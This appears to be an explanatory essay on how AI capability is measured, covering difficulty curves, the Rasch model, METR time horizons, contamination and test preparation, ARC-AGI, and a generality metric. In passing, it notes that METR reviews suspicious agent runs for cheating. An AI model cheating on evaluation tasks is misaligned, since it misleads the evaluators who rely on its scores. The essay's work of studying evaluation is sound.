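Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

For A, the area is 6 × 1 = 6. For B, it is 2 × 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 6. Success rates have no unit, so capability is measured in units of difficulty. With real data, a tester can sort the instances into bands of difficulty, average the results in each band and add up the area, without assuming a particular shape for the curve.

A's capability of 6 is also its level in Carroll's sense, but B's 6 is only a total because B has no such level. Generality is how closely a system's curve resembles a step, and it has to be measured separately from capability.

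B's total also depends on where the test ends. B was still solving every X at difficulty 10, the hardest level the tester had. If the scale ran to 14 and B still solved every X, B's area would be 2 + 12 × 0.5 = 8, while A's would stay at 6. The area is complete only if the curve reaches zero within the range of the test.

### The unit of difficulty

Suppose a second tester ranks the instances in the same order as the first but squares all the difficulties. An instance at 3 moves to 9, and the scale now ends at 100. The test results don't change. A's curve now drops at 36, so its area is 36. B solves everything up to 4 and half of the rest, so its area is 4 + 96 × 0.5 = 52. The two systems were level on the original scale, but now B is well ahead. Taking square roots instead puts A slightly ahead.

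| Scale | Capability of A | Capability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of difficulty | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Original difficulty | 6 | 6 |
| Difficulty squared | 36 | 52 |

Stretching the top of the scale gives hard instances more weight. On the squared scale, an instance at 9 counts nine times as much as an instance at 1. Choosing a unit of difficulty is therefore the same kind of decision as choosing how much of the test should be X, but it is easier to overlook.

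The effect can be very large. If the original difficulties were logarithms, like Kt, someone might prefer to count search steps directly and replace each difficulty h with 2^h. A's capability would then be 63 and B's 513.

If one system's success rate is at least as high as another's at every difficulty, its area is at least as large however the difficulty scale is stretched. When the curves cross, as those of A and B do at 6, stretching the scale can change which area is larger. Two clean step curves never cross in this way, which is one reason Carroll's definition works well for even performers. For uneven ones, a tester has to defend the unit of difficulty as well as the order. Kt's unit is defensible because each one means a doubling of search, but somebody who pays for search by the hour could reasonably prefer to use the number of search steps.

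### The Rasch model

Most psychometricians estimate ability by fitting a model instead of measuring an area. The simplest is the one-parameter logistic model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P(solved) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

θ is the ability of the person or machine, and b is the difficulty of the item on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units above. This also settles the unit, because one unit of advantage always multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7.

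To estimate θ when the difficulties are already known, the tester looks for the value that makes the observed results most probable. The calculation leads to one condition:

r = Σ P(θ, b)

The left side is r, the number of items solved. The right side sums over all the items in the test to give the number that a person with ability θ would solve on average. The condition includes the difficulties of all the items but not which ones the person solved, so anyone who solves the same number of items on the same test gets the same estimate.

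On a test with four items of difficulty −2, −1, 1 and 2, one person solves only the two easiest and another solves only the two hardest. Both have solved two items, and both get an ability estimate of exactly 0. At that ability, however, the model gives the first pattern a probability of about 41% and the second about 0.1%, a ratio of roughly 400 to 1. This ratio is the same at every value of θ, so it does not affect the ability estimate. Psychometricians use such differences in probability in person-fit statistics, which flag results that are very unlikely under the model.

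For the same reason, the Rasch model cannot distinguish A from B on the evenly spread test. They solve the same number of items, so it gives them the same ability estimate.

Supporters of the model consider this a strength. If the model is right, the total score contains all the information the results give about θ, and the pattern of right and wrong answers adds nothing. Unlike raw percentages, the model also lets a tester who knows the difficulties give easy items to a weak pupil and hard ones to a strong pupil and still place both on one scale. All of this assumes that the difficulties are the same for everyone who takes the test, and they usually come from fitting the model to human results. That is a strong assumption to make about a machine. It fails for B, because a Y of difficulty 3 is harder for B than an X of difficulty 10.

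The method also gives no finite estimate of θ when a system solves every item or none. A perfect score can't satisfy the condition, because the expected number of failures is above zero at any finite ability. The test can then only put a lower limit on the system's ability. This has become a practical problem for the best-known graded test of AI systems.

### METR's time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long the system itself takes, which is usually several times less. The tasks in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across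 Domains?* (2025) ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work, and nearly all of them involved software or research.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on estimates. An AI system then tries each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as:

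P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

t is the human time for the task, and h is the system's 50% horizon. This is the Rasch model with the logarithm of h as ability and the logarithm of t as difficulty, except that each system also has its own slope, β. The slope makes the pattern of successes matter. A system that solved only the longest half of the tasks would get a curve that rose with difficulty, and anyone looking at the plot would see that something was wrong.

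The slope also determines how much shorter the horizon is when a user requires more reliability. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), so it is half the 50% horizon with a slope of 2 and a quarter with a slope of 1. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon on the same chart as 4 hours. If both figures are exact, the slope is 1, and extrapolating the same curve gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR declines to publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimates badly.

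The 50% figure is an average across tasks of about that length, and a system's chance of success on any one of them may be far from even. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest. The time a task takes people therefore leaves out much of what made these tasks hard for GPT-5, even within a class as narrow as METR's.

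### Objections to human time as a scale

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks, one of which took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes, but he regards human time as the wrong measure of difficulty. He mocks the inference from the graph to cognitive tasks in general by asking whether a model could circle each r in "strawberry". A person can do that in seconds, so the example illustrates Moravec's point. Marcus is right to object to extending METR's results to all cognitive tasks. His objection has less force against using human time within software engineering, where longer tasks are harder for AI systems on average.

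A task can also take longer just because there is more of it. A thousand sums take longer than one but are no more difficult. METR tries to exclude such cases by requiring each task to be a coherent unit that several workers couldn't easily split between them. It regards a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The conversion from human time to difficulty for machines is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, while elsewhere the assumption was close to correct. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold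 improvement. As with the squared scale, a reader can trust the order of the systems more than the distances between them.

The human times also have errors. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they come from a very small and biased sample of people. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and ErnestScribbler (2026) finds in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for them raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler also calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

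METR suspects a bias the other way. Its professionals start each task without the background a regular employee would have, so its times are probably longer than an experienced employee would need.

Errors that affect all the systems alike distort comparisons over time less. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% whatever he varied. In its first paper, METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024.

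### When the tasks run out

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on it (METR, 2026). Most of the new horizons fell within the confidence intervals of the old ones. Within weeks the new set was also becoming too easy. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The set contains few very long tasks, and the human times for those are more often guesses than the times for shorter tasks.

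Lee (2026) explains the upper end of that interval in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. To locate a system's horizon, METR needs tasks that the system solves and harder ones that it doesn't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left to show where its successes would stop. Lee quotes David Rein, a METR researcher, who called the measurement "extremely noisy".

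Since May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that time horizons measured above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. This is a milder form of the problem with a perfect score, for which the Rasch model can't give a finite estimate of ability. Claude Mythos Preview's figure of "at least 16 hours" is best read as a lower limit, so subtracting it from another model's horizon, or dividing one by the other, would be a mistake.

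Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) is an update that METR published in November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some of these tasks test judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks change the class being measured, whereas harder tasks of the old kind would extend the scale upwards. A single time horizon covering both kinds would depend on the proportion of each.

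### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR has looked for similar trends outside software, in fields such as self-driving and operating ordinary computer programs, often with less reliable data. It found similar exponential growth but different horizons, and it expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. With a range of three orders of magnitude, a system could have a horizon of 16 hours in one kind of work and about one minute in another.

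Ordinary software work may also differ from METR's tasks. METR scores its tasks automatically, which favours problems with a definite answer, and the systems don't have to deal with other people. METR reports that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically. Naam compares METR's chart with figures from inside AI companies and finds 80% horizons of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes a correction in the company's favour for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Both are far below the 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the models, the ways of timing the work and the criteria for success all differ.

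OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they succeeded on 35%, up from 13%. Success fell as human time grew, as METR's scale assumes, but it also varied greatly with the kind of work. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Some of that difference may come from the length of the tasks. The rest would be unevenness like B's, within a single company's AI research.

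## Separating ability from preparation for the test

In the late 1970s William Chase and Anders Ericsson, psychologists at Carnegie-Mellon University, paid an undergraduate to practise repeating random digits. At first the student, whom they called S.F., could repeat about seven after a single hearing, as most people can. Two years later he could repeat about 80. Psychologists use this test, the digit span, to measure short-term memory, and have found it related to scores on intelligence tests. Anyone who knew only S.F.'s final score would have thought his short-term memory was more than ten times the normal size, but his span for letters was still about seven.

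### How S.F. reached 80 digits

Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported in 1980 that S.F. needed more than 230 hours of practice to go from recalling 7 digits to recalling 79. In the sessions, which Chase and Ericsson (1980) describe in *Skilled Memory*, an experimenter read out digits at one per second and S.F. repeated them in order. The next sequence was one digit longer if he got them all right and one digit shorter if he made a mistake.

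On the fourth day S.F. explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his digit span jumped, because he had started to turn the digits into running times. He was a very good long-distance runner, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, near the world record for the mile. He turned groups that could not be times into ages, so 893 became 89.3, a very old man.

This code alone would have taken him to 28 digits at most, or seven groups of four. Chase and Ericsson (1979), in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, explain that he got further by deciding in advance how to arrange the groups into larger ones, so that he could find each group again. Another volunteer invented a similar code from dates and times of day but never made such a plan. She practised for about a hundred hours and got stuck at about 18 digits.

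S.F.'s short-term memory does not seem to have grown. He almost never rehearsed more than six digits at once. When Chase and Ericsson switched him from digits to letters after three months of practice, his span dropped to about six consonants, because he could not remember letters as running times.

Preparation had raised S.F.'s attainment on one test without raising the ability that psychologists use the test to measure. Before the training, his digit span was a good guide to his letter span, but afterwards it was more than ten times as large. Chase and Ericsson could not have learned this from the digit scores alone, but they also had a record of his practice and his score on a second test, for which he had not practised.

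S.F.'s final score was not good evidence of an unusual talent for memorising. Chase and Ericsson taught his system to a second runner, who after about 75 hours was ahead of where S.F. had been after the same amount of practice. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two more people with average spans who learned to reproduce 80 to 90 digits, some of them presented much more slowly, by turning them into historical dates or the names of objects.

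Savants show a similar gap between one skill and their other abilities. Some people with an intellectual disability can name the weekday of a date decades away within seconds. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from practice, because researchers usually meet savants after the skill has developed. Chase and Ericsson describe the same problem in studies of experts in general, and they started with a person of average memory to avoid it.

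### A program with an average IQ

Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, prepared a machine for a test roughly as S.F. had prepared himself. They noticed that most IQ questions come in a small number of formats, and they wrote a program with routines for a few of them. It averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests. The program identifies a question's format by looking for keywords. For a number series, it checks whether the numbers rise by a constant amount, grow by a constant factor or follow some other familiar rule. For a word puzzle, it searches a list of about 25,000 words.

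Sanghi and Dowe helped the program a good deal by retyping most of the questions in a form it could read. For example, one puzzle, written "wi..nt", asks for letters that complete one word and begin another, and they had to enter it as "2-wi-nt". For multiple-choice questions that they could not enter, such as those with pictures, they gave the program the score it would get on average by guessing.

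The program scored 95 or more on nine of the twelve tests, with an average of 106. On the other three it scored 84, 60 and 59. Sanghi and Dowe explain that it did well on tests that mostly involve mathematics and logical patterns, and badly on those that require general knowledge and language. They also warn that a small change in the wording of a question could make it fail.

Eight years later, IBM's Watson computer beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In *A challenge to Watson*, Detterman (2011) offered to have researchers on human intelligence build a unique set of tests that would give any computer a real IQ score. At the first level of his challenge, programmers could supply the computer with data and methods for organising the data afterwards. At the second level, they had to supply all the methods before the computer received any data, and the computer had to organise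 the information by itself, as people do. Detterman would count a computer as truly intelligent only if it passed the second level.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a third-year student had already taken up the challenge with the 2003 program, a project that took a quarter of a semester. They accepted that the program perhaps qualified only for the first level, because its programmer had seen the types of question in advance. But it had also passed unseen tests, which is closer to the second level. In their view, its success showed only that IQ tests don't measure intelligence in machines.

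Psychologists could have assembled a set of tests that the program would fail. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expected programmers to then improve the program, and psychologists to respond with stranger questions. They compared this to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Website owners choose CAPTCHAs that people can solve and current machines can't, and have to replace them when machines catch up. IQ questions chosen this way would separate people from the machines of a particular year, but they wouldn't measure intelligence any better.

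They wanted tests with a theoretical basis instead, like the C-test, which uses the theory of computation to set the difficulty of its items. Even on the C-test, the 2003 program could solve some of the difficult items and score slightly better than people overall. A sound scale of difficulty therefore does not protect a test against preparation. A programmer who knows that every item is a letter series can write a few routines that solve many of them.

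Detterman's second level was a better idea than his first, but it would not settle much today. A language model arguably meets his condition, because its developers write its learning method before it receives any data, but that data may still include thousands of IQ questions with their answers.

### Buying skill

Chollet argues that developers can increase a system's skill at a task by building in prior knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by providing more training data. With either method, they can raise its score as high as they like without making the system better at handling what it was not prepared for.

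His example of using data to gain skill is a program with a table that pairs situations from a video game with the right action for each. When the program meets a new situation, it finds the most similar one in the table and takes the same action. With enough entries, it could play any video game extremely well. Adding entries fills the gaps between known situations, but the program can still handle a new one only by looking for a close match.

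OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. After OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it.

Chollet's comparison of the neural networks of 2019 to his table has held up less well than the rest of his argument. Language models trained on more text became better at many tasks at once, including some for which nobody had deliberately trained them. He had acknowledged that such methods might generalise more strongly, but argued that high skill at a known task could not show this, because unlimited training could explain the skill equally well.

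### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, a system's contribution to the measure has roughly this form:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Skill is the level of performance that the tester requires. The other three quantities are measured relative to the length of the shortest program that reaches this level. Priors are the share of that program's information that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant, new information that the system receives during training, added up step by step. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program's information that is still missing from the untrained system and the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples, taken together. The full formula also weights each task by its value,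 accounts for how likely the system is to learn it, and averages over all the tasks in question.

Suppose two learners reach the same skill level, scored as 1. The first starts with little knowledge of the task, while developers have built most of the solution into the second.

| | First learner | Second learner |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.6 | 0.1 |
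| Result | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 | 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11 |

The two systems would score the same on a test of skill, but on Chollet's measure the first is more than 13 times as intelligent. If developers had built the complete solution into a system, generalisation difficulty would be zero, and so would the system's score on this measure, however well it performed the task.

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. Chollet suggests a practical substitute. The tester chooses systems with similar prior knowledge, sets a level of skill that all of them can reach, and sees which needs the least experience to get there.

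*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficiency at acquiring skills is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole everyday notion. The doubt seems reasonable. A doctor who makes a difficult diagnosis from 30 years of experience gets little credit under the definition, because it divides by experience. Chollet would answer that the diagnosis is a skill, and skill is only the product of intelligence. He does not claim that his definition is the only valid one. It is probably best to use the definition for claims about learning and to measure knowledge separately.

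### The ARC-AGI series

To put the idea into practice, Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which the second grid follows from the first by an unstated rule. The person or machine must work out the rule and draw the second grid for a new example. They get three attempts, and only an exact answer counts.

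The first version, from 2019, controlled for priors by requiring no language and only knowledge that Chollet thought people have from birth or soon after, such as what an object is, how to count small numbers, and basic geometry. It controlled for experience by giving only a few examples of each rule, and for developers' knowledge by keeping 200 of its 1,000 tasks private. A typical person could solve most of the evaluation tasks without practice.

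The ARC tests did not control how much computing a system used. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% on hidden tasks, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had also trained the model on three-quarters of the public training tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. High scores later became cheaper, however. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google's model scored 98% at 52 cents a task.

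ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), its designers made the tasks harder to solve by computing power alone, and the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private tasks. Google announced a score of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. The difference between the two scores is not a clean measure of progress, because the competition limited computing much more strictly and used a different hidden set of tasks.

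ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small interactive environments that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and the rules by acting. People can solve all of them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best leading model scored 0.5% at release. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test and 99.9% in another on 3 September.

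The two tests of GPT-6 Astra used the same model and environments but different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model, manages what stays in its context and carries out its actions. The model scored lower with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and higher with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing long contexts.

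The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The 99.9% figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know what OpenAI's model can do with OpenAI's software. Neither figure shows how much of the result is due to preparation for this test. Software for managing long contexts is useful in almost any long task, so the 37-point gap isn't evidence that OpenAI built the software for ARC-AGI-3. But comparing 99.9% with another model's score on the Standard harness would give OpenAI's model credit for help that the other model did not have.

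Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's comparison with CAPTCHAs fits this history rather well. Each version was easy for people and hard for the machines of its time, and the designers made a new one when machines improved. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Chollet chose the tasks using a stated theory of what they should measure, and each new version removed a specific way to score well without the ability being tested. Still, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that the series may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. The rapid rise in scores does not answer that objection, because either better general learning or better preparation for puzzles of this kind would produce it.

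### Contamination and training on the test task

Language models learn from much of the public internet, where test questions and their answers often appear. Researchers call the presence of test items in training data contamination. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews how this happens. A model may train on the items themselves, on paraphrases that a search for identical text will miss, or on other datasets derived from the test. Training and test examples may also come from the same source, so that knowing one helps with the other.

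Developers can detect some preparation for a test by comparing training tasks with test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of all 1,535 of its training tasks, which involve working through a computer's command line, with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The researchers looked for identical passages, then near-duplicates, then tasks with similar meaning, which is more thorough than searching only for matching text. Even if this check found no overlap, the model would still have practised on more than a thousand command-line tasks before taking tests such as Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks.

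Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this second kind of preparation in *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence*. They do not regard it as cheating. Developers who know that people will judge their model by multiple-choice exams may include many multiple-choice questions in its training. The problem is that some developers do this much more than others.

Researchers compared more than 50 openly available language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models released after November 2023 did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computing. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on data relevant to each test. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' advantage essentially disappeared.

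This does not by itself prove that the newer models had trained for the tests, but another experiment supports that explanation. On two benchmarks that were not multiple-choice, newer models had no clear advantage given the same amount of computing. When the researchers rewrote the questions in the style of MMLU, an advantage appeared, and after equal training it disappeared. The rewritten questions required the same knowledge, so the most likely cause is familiarity with the format.

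The study also bears on claims that an ability emerges suddenly once models reach a certain size. On MMLU, smaller models had scored no better than guessing, while larger ones did well. After the additional training, smaller models also scored above chance, and scores rose gradually with size. The original jump was probably due partly to larger models being able to handle the test's format without that training.

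These results are from 2024 and concern models much weaker than today's. The method is now more useful than the numbers because it separates ability from preparation for the test, either of which can produce a high leaderboard score.

### Four remedies

Testers can keep the items hidden, as psychologists routinely do, though AI researchers have usually published their benchmarks. Hernández-Orallo suggests a program that generates new problems during the test, so that there are no fixed items to leak. Both methods prevent memorisation of answers but not preparation for a known kind of item. Sanghi and Dowe's program, or one that switches between specialised programs, can handle a question it has never seen if the format is familiar.

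Hidden items also become less reliable with repeated use. *BAITBENCH* lists repeated testing on the same hidden set as one way information reaches developers. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a system on the same 100 hidden items. If each version would solve 60% of such items in the long run, and their results vary independently, the best version will score about 72% by chance alone. The developer can then publish a score about 12 points too high without seeing any of the items. Limiting the number of attempts helps, and so does a final test on items that nobody has used before.

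New types of item are a stronger remedy, because they also remove the benefit of knowing the format. Switching S.F. from digits to letters was such a change. But a type is new only once, so the tester has to keep changing types, which makes this year's scores hard to compare with last year's. The tester also has to decide which new types test the same ability. Outsiders seldom know what was in a language model's training data, so they may think a puzzle is new when the model has trained on thousands like it.

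Equal preparation works well for comparing systems. Suppose system B scores 100% on X because of practice that system A never had. If the tester then trains both on the same large set of X problems, A catches up.

| Test | A before | A after | B before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| X only | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Y only | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Half X, half Y | 60% | 80% | 60% |

The two systems tied on the even mix before the training, but A now leads by 20 points. If A had stayed at 60% on X, unequal practice would have been a much less likely explanation for B's lead. This is essentially the method of Dominguez-Olmedo and his colleagues. It requires permission to train the systems, which developers of closed models may not give, and the result applies to specially trained versions that perhaps nobody uses.

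The last remedy is to measure learning during the test. It would have worked well for S.F., whose early progress was very similar to that of two students in a 1929 study who reached 14 digits after about 50 hours. A tester who measured his rate of learning rather than his final span would have found nothing remarkable about him.

Previous training can affect learning too. The second runner learned faster than S.F. because Chase and Ericsson had told him the method. Similarly, a developer can train a model on thousands of games until it is good at working out unfamiliar ones, which would help on ARC-AGI-3. Whether to call that preparation or a real gain in ability depends on how different the test games are from the practice games.

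All four remedies work better with a record of what the system has practised. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which adapts animal-cognition tests for AI, notes that researchers who test animals consider an animal's evolutionary history, previous training and familiarity with the equipment. If two AI agents differ in both learning method and training course, a higher score for one shows only that its combination worked better. New types of item plus a training record are probably the best evidence for a claim about general ability. Hidden items are enough when the claim is about one known kind of task and the only worry is leaked answers.

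### Whether ability and achievement really differ

All of this assumes that ability exists apart from preparation. In 1927 the American psychologist Truman Kelley warned against what he called the jangle fallacy, the belief that two things must be different because they have different names. His example was intelligence and school achievement, for which psychologists had separate tests that measured largely the same thing. Carroll, too, used "ability" for both intelligence and achievement.

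Anne Anastasi, who wrote a standard textbook on psychological testing, later argued that every ability test measures developed abilities. She placed tests on a continuum from those that require specific experience to those that require only general experience. A final exam for a course is at the specific end because it requires what that course taught. Tests of general reading or verbal reasoning fall in between, and puzzles made of abstract shapes are near the general end. Even these puzzles require some experience, such as with drawings on paper. On this view, S.F.'s digit span always reflected some preparation, because he had been using numbers since childhood.

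The distinction between ability and preparation is more than verbal, although the objection is right that no test measures ability free of all preparation. Before the study, S.F. had roughly as much experience with numbers as any student, and his digit span agreed with his letter span. His 250 hours of practice were far from ordinary experience, and after them the two spans no longer agreed. Ability and achievement differ by degree, as Anastasi's continuum implies, but a large difference of degree can make one inference sound and another worthless.

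The case of S.F. also suggests that a test's place on the continuum depends on the test-taker's history as well as on the items. Over two years, the digit span test moved from one end of the continuum towards the other for him, while it stayed where it was for everyone else. Similarly, a puzzle made of abstract shapes may be close to a test of ability for a child who has never seen one, but close to a course exam for a model that has trained on a million of them. Researchers who use factor analysis to ask whether language models show ability or achievement face the same difficulty.

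How much this matters depends on the claim. A claim that a system can learn unfamiliar work needs evidence from tasks for which the system had little preparation. If the system has a single fixed use, its attainment may be all that matters, and preparation is a sensible way to improve it. S.F. would have been a good clerk for a company that needed long card numbers repeated. The company would have needed to know his span for letters only if the job also included booking references.

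## Measuring whether success is even across kinds of task

After two years of practice, S.F. could repeat about 80 digits but only about seven letters, and an average of the two would have been misleading about both. The same problem arises with systems A and B. Both have a capability of 6, defined as the area under the curve of success rate against difficulty. But A solves every task up to difficulty 6, whereas B solves all tasks of kind X and fails all tasks of kind Y above difficulty 2.

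Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed reporting a measure of generality alongside capability. They call a system fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. An assistant that can do all simple tasks but nothing harder is more general in this sense than a savant.

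A more obvious measure, how much a system's scores vary from one task to the next, can mislead. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show this with two invented agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks. One does very well on some tasks and gets nothing on two, which makes it look like the specialist, but its scores vary only because the tasks differ in difficulty. It solves the easy items and fails the hard ones. The other has similar scores on all six tasks but fails every item in one of four subject areas, easy or hard. Its task scores don't show this because the items from that area are scattered among the tasks.

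### Spread and normalised generality

Write C for capability and ψ(h) for the success rate at difficulty h. The method needs one more quantity, M, which weights each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

Dividing M by C gives the average difficulty of a system's successes. A's successes lie evenly between 0 and 6, so their average difficulty is 3, which is half its capability. The same is true of any system that solves everything up to its level and nothing above, and M is then C²/2. Any other system with the same capability has failed some easier instances and solved harder ones instead, so its M is larger. Spread measures the excess:

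S = √(2M − C²)

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. Taking the square root gives S the same units as difficulty. If a system's success rate falls with difficulty along a cumulative normal curve, S is the standard deviation of that normal distribution.

A's spread is 0, which makes its generality infinite, and an infinite score is awkward to compare with anything. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore also define a normalised version. Let q be the top of the difficulty scale. A system with the same success rate at every difficulty has S² = C(q − C). The least general arrangement, in which a system solves only the hardest instances, has exactly twice that. This suggests the formula:

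normalised generality = 1 − S² / (C(q − C))

The measure is 1 for a system like A, 0 for one whose success is unrelated to difficulty, and −1 for one that solves only the hardest instances. We can show the whole range by adding a system R, which solves every instance from difficulty 4 to 10 and none below 4.

| | System A | System B | System R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (C) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| M | 18 | 26 | 42 |
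| Average difficulty of successes | 3 | 4.3 | 7 |
| Spread (S) | 0 | 4 | 6.9 |
| Normalised generality | 1 | 0.33 | −1 |

For B, the spread is √(52 − 36) = 4, and the normalised generality is 1 − 16/24 = 0.33.

The paper's formula has a square root over the corresponding fraction. This is probably a slip, since every system that scores above 0 would then need the square root of a negative number. Without the root, the formula gives the paper's stated range of −1 to 1. The calculations behind the published results may instead have taken the root of the fraction's absolute value and then restored the sign, in which case B would score 0.58. The order of systems on the same test would be the same either way, but the paper's intermediate values are slightly uncertain.

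Normalised generality simplifies to the average difficulty of the failures minus the average difficulty of the successes, divided by half the length of the scale, so a tester can calculate it by hand. A's failures average 8 and its successes 3. The difference of 5 is half the scale, so A scores 1. B's failures average 6 and its successes 4.33, so B scores 1.67/5 = 0.33. Because the score depends only on how much harder the failures are than the successes on average, it is easy to explain to a buyer, but very different patterns of failure can produce the same number.

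### Results from mazes, letter series and flowers

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the method to people, other animals and machines. On 23 Elithorn mazes with difficulties from 8.88 to 19.41, the 496 people had an average normalised generality of 0.31. The 66 people (13.31%) who did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones had negative values.

Some of the 66 may have scored below zero by chance. Suppose somebody solves half of 23 evenly graded mazes, and difficulty has no effect on which half. Their score would vary around 0 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. With that much noise, somebody whose true value was 0.31 would get a negative score about one time in ten, which is not much less than the observed 13%. The paper gives five items as a rough minimum for the method, but with five items the standard deviation would be about 0.6, which is far too large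 for judging an individual.

Factor analysis of the same results gave no sign of a general ability, since no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the differences between people. But factor analysis describes the group, and some individuals in it had very even results. An individual measure is especially useful for machines, because adding fifty copies of one unusual program to a group of test-takers can change every correlation in the group. The copies don't change the generality of any program, as long as the task difficulties aren't calculated from the group's results.

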